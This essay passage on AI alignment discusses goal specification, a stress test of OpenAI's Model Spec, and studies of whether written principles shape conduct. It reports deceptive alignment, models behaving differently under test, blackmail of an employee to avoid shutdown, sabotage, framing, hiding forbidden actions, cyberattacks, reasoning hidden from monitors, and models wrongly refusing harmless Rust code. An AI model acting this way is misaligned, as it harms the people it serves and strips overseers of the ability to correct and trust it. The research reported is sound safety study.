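Supporters of MIRI's view argue that false beliefs make an AI fail at tasks in a way that bad preferences don't. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will probably also reason badly about economics, so training on any demanding task pushes it to reason better. But an AI can be just as good at chemistry without caring about people. On this view, an AI comes to understand human values as a by-product of general ability, but developers have to train it separately to share them.

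Critics reply that developers control the training and can use it to penalize bad behaviour. If half the training examples test whether the model behaves well, bad behaviour lowers its score as much as false beliefs do. Training can also correct increasingly subtle mistakes. A model that learns never to lie will get a bad score for telling a murderer where his victim is hiding, and will then learn the exception.

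That works for mistakes that affect the score. But a model with some other goal might behave well during training because it expects that to serve its goal later. Training may not produce such models, but if it did, they would get the same scores as a model that really cares about people. Even a perfect score on every training case therefore doesn't establish which goal a model has learned.

### The length of a specification that refers to a model

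A program can now use human values as a specification by including one short instruction, such as "ask the model how good this outcome is". If I is the instruction and M is the model, the complete specification has length

|I| + |M|

M is enormous, even if I is a single sentence. A fairly small model, with 20 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, takes up 40 gigabytes. All of it belongs to the trusted base, because a fault anywhere in the model could change its judgement.

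A mathematician can check the definitions behind Fermat's Last Theorem because they are short, but nobody can check 40 gigabytes of parameters that way. This fits what Yudkowsky wrote, that a message describing a person's judgements would have to be finite but not small. Training has made that message much easier to produce, but it is still neither short nor readable.

Better models make human values easier to describe, but that isn't enough to make training find them, because other goals become easier to describe too, including ones people would regret. Suppose several goals fit the training data equally well, and each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that the model learns it. If "do what is good for people" takes 30 bits and "do what people will rate highly" takes 25, the wrong goal is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. A better model might reduce these lengths to 20 and 15 bits,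 but the ratio would still be 32. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

### A stress test of written rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions and ambiguities in it.

They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in each pair. They also wanted two versions of each request in which the user clearly favours one of the values. After they removed failed attempts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained. In one of them, a user who is about to address a company's board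 wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's computing costs.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A language model then scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 for strong opposition to 6 for strong support. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as

D = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores for the two values. They counted a D of at least 1.5 as high. If six models score 1 and the other six score 4, for example, D is exactly 1.5.

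In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. The companies train their models on different principles, so these totals don't measure faults in any one document.

The more useful test checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's Model Spec, then the only detailed public document of its kind. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each answer complied. The table counts an answer as flagged if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row is based on 1,000 scenarios.

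| Scenarios | No model flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues think that cases where all five OpenAI models fail often reveal a fault in the document. If the models try very different answers and none is acceptable, perhaps no acceptable answer exists. All five failed in 0.7% of scenarios where the models had low disagreement and 9.7% of those where they had high disagreement.

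For example, some requests involve information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate uses in research. Helping may break a safety rule, but refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions". In another case, a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and another the market, and the judges thought both violated the rule to take an objective point of view. It isn't clear what an objective answer would have been.

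Five failures don't prove that a sixth answer would also fail, because OpenAI trained all five models and they may share a fault unrelated to the document. People can sometimes prove that the requirements in a formal specification contradict each other, which allows a stronger conclusion. When rules in a written document conflict, the model picks one, and people may not notice the conflict.

The judges often disagreed. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Agreement was 0.42 on a standard measure where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

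Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the document, not carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided it. o3 accepted the response because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two established theories was itself inaccurate. In another, the model refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang. Gemini 2.5 Pro defended the refusal as the judgement of a conscientious employee, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that users could have their own family's text rewritten as they liked. Human readers could easily disagree about both cases.

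Some of the gaps may not be faults. When a user wanted to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The judges considered every answer compliant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the document lacks the detail to distinguish good answers from mediocre ones. But a specification can leave choices open, as seL4's did for its scheduler, and this one is incomplete only if OpenAI cares whether its models suggest alternatives.

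The study also doesn't show how often such problems occur in ordinary use, since the researchers designed every scenario to be difficult. Even so, all five models failed on only about one in 90 randomly chosen scenarios. Most everyday requests probably raise no conflict between principles.

### Whether written principles shape conduct

A clear document is of little use if training doesn't make the model follow it. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can achieve its goal by doing something wrong. In one, the agent learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

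They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved across the three dilemmas:

| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss ethics more | about 3% |
| A larger set of these, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

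Training the model on examples of good behaviour in situations very like the tests helped only a little. Examples that also explained why the behaviour was good worked much better.

The last row is the most surprising. In those examples, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so they are quite different from the tests. Training on them still worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the tests. The resulting model also did better on a broader set of automated tests for bad behaviour.

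Training a model on cases close to the test can make it look better behaved than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can remove the measured symptom without fixing the underlying problem.

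They also taught models the constitution, using documents about it and stories about AI characters who act well. None of this material targeted blackmail, but in one experiment the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests that they weren't just memorising it. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm.

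However, the models didn't fully adopt the character the document describes. They answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked "what do you think", and even Claude Opus 4.5 did this. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A specification of Claude's conduct may therefore cover less of the model's behaviour than its writers intend.

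These are strong results for a method that needs so little formal specification, but Kutasov and colleagues don't regard the method as a complete solution. They don't expect the training to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other tasks reward cheating. Developers would also have to make those rewards consistent with the constitution, which brings back the problem of writing a reward without loopholes. The paper's tests also can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't cover.

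*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is a less encouraging account from another Anthropic team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions serious misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems outside fictional tests, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

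The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training generalised badly, and had to try many kinds of data to find some that did better. Their success shows that training on principles can carry over to distant tests, while Lindsey's assessment suggests that developers can't count on it. Lindsey's post is seven months newer and covers more capable models, but it summarises a team's priorities rather than reporting a controlled experiment.

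In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says most current language models are pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. If Hubinger is right, today's models behaving well is only limited evidence that current methods will work on much more capable systems.

### Checking what the model takes the words to mean

A written constitution doesn't have to define words like "harm" and "honest", because the model already has some idea of what they mean. But someone has to check whether that idea is right. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, larger models wrongly refused a user's request for Rust code that uses "unsafe" types, which are an ordinary part of the language. Smaller models recognised that the request was harmless.

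Nobody has proved that an AI model follows its constitution the way seL4's refinement proof shows that its code follows its specification. To state such a theorem, people would need an exact account of which conduct the constitution allows, and even three capable models often disagree about that. They would then have to prove that the theorem holds for every answer a very large neural network could give.

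What developers have instead is testing. Suppose a model passes n independent tests without misbehaving. With 95% confidence, its true rate of misbehaviour in such situations is below about

3 / n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when an input looks like a test, so it gives no assurance about the unfamiliar situations that worry people most.

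The checking also has to be repeated for each new model, because a new model may interpret the same constitution differently. A proof about a program, by contrast, stays valid as long as the program, the specification and the assumptions stay the same.

Working in ordinary language lets people ask a model to explain its reasoning and see how it applies the rules. Critics of MIRI mentioned this as one way good language ability makes AI safer. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and expects checks that rely on a model's words to become less effective. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect the model's internal activity directly.
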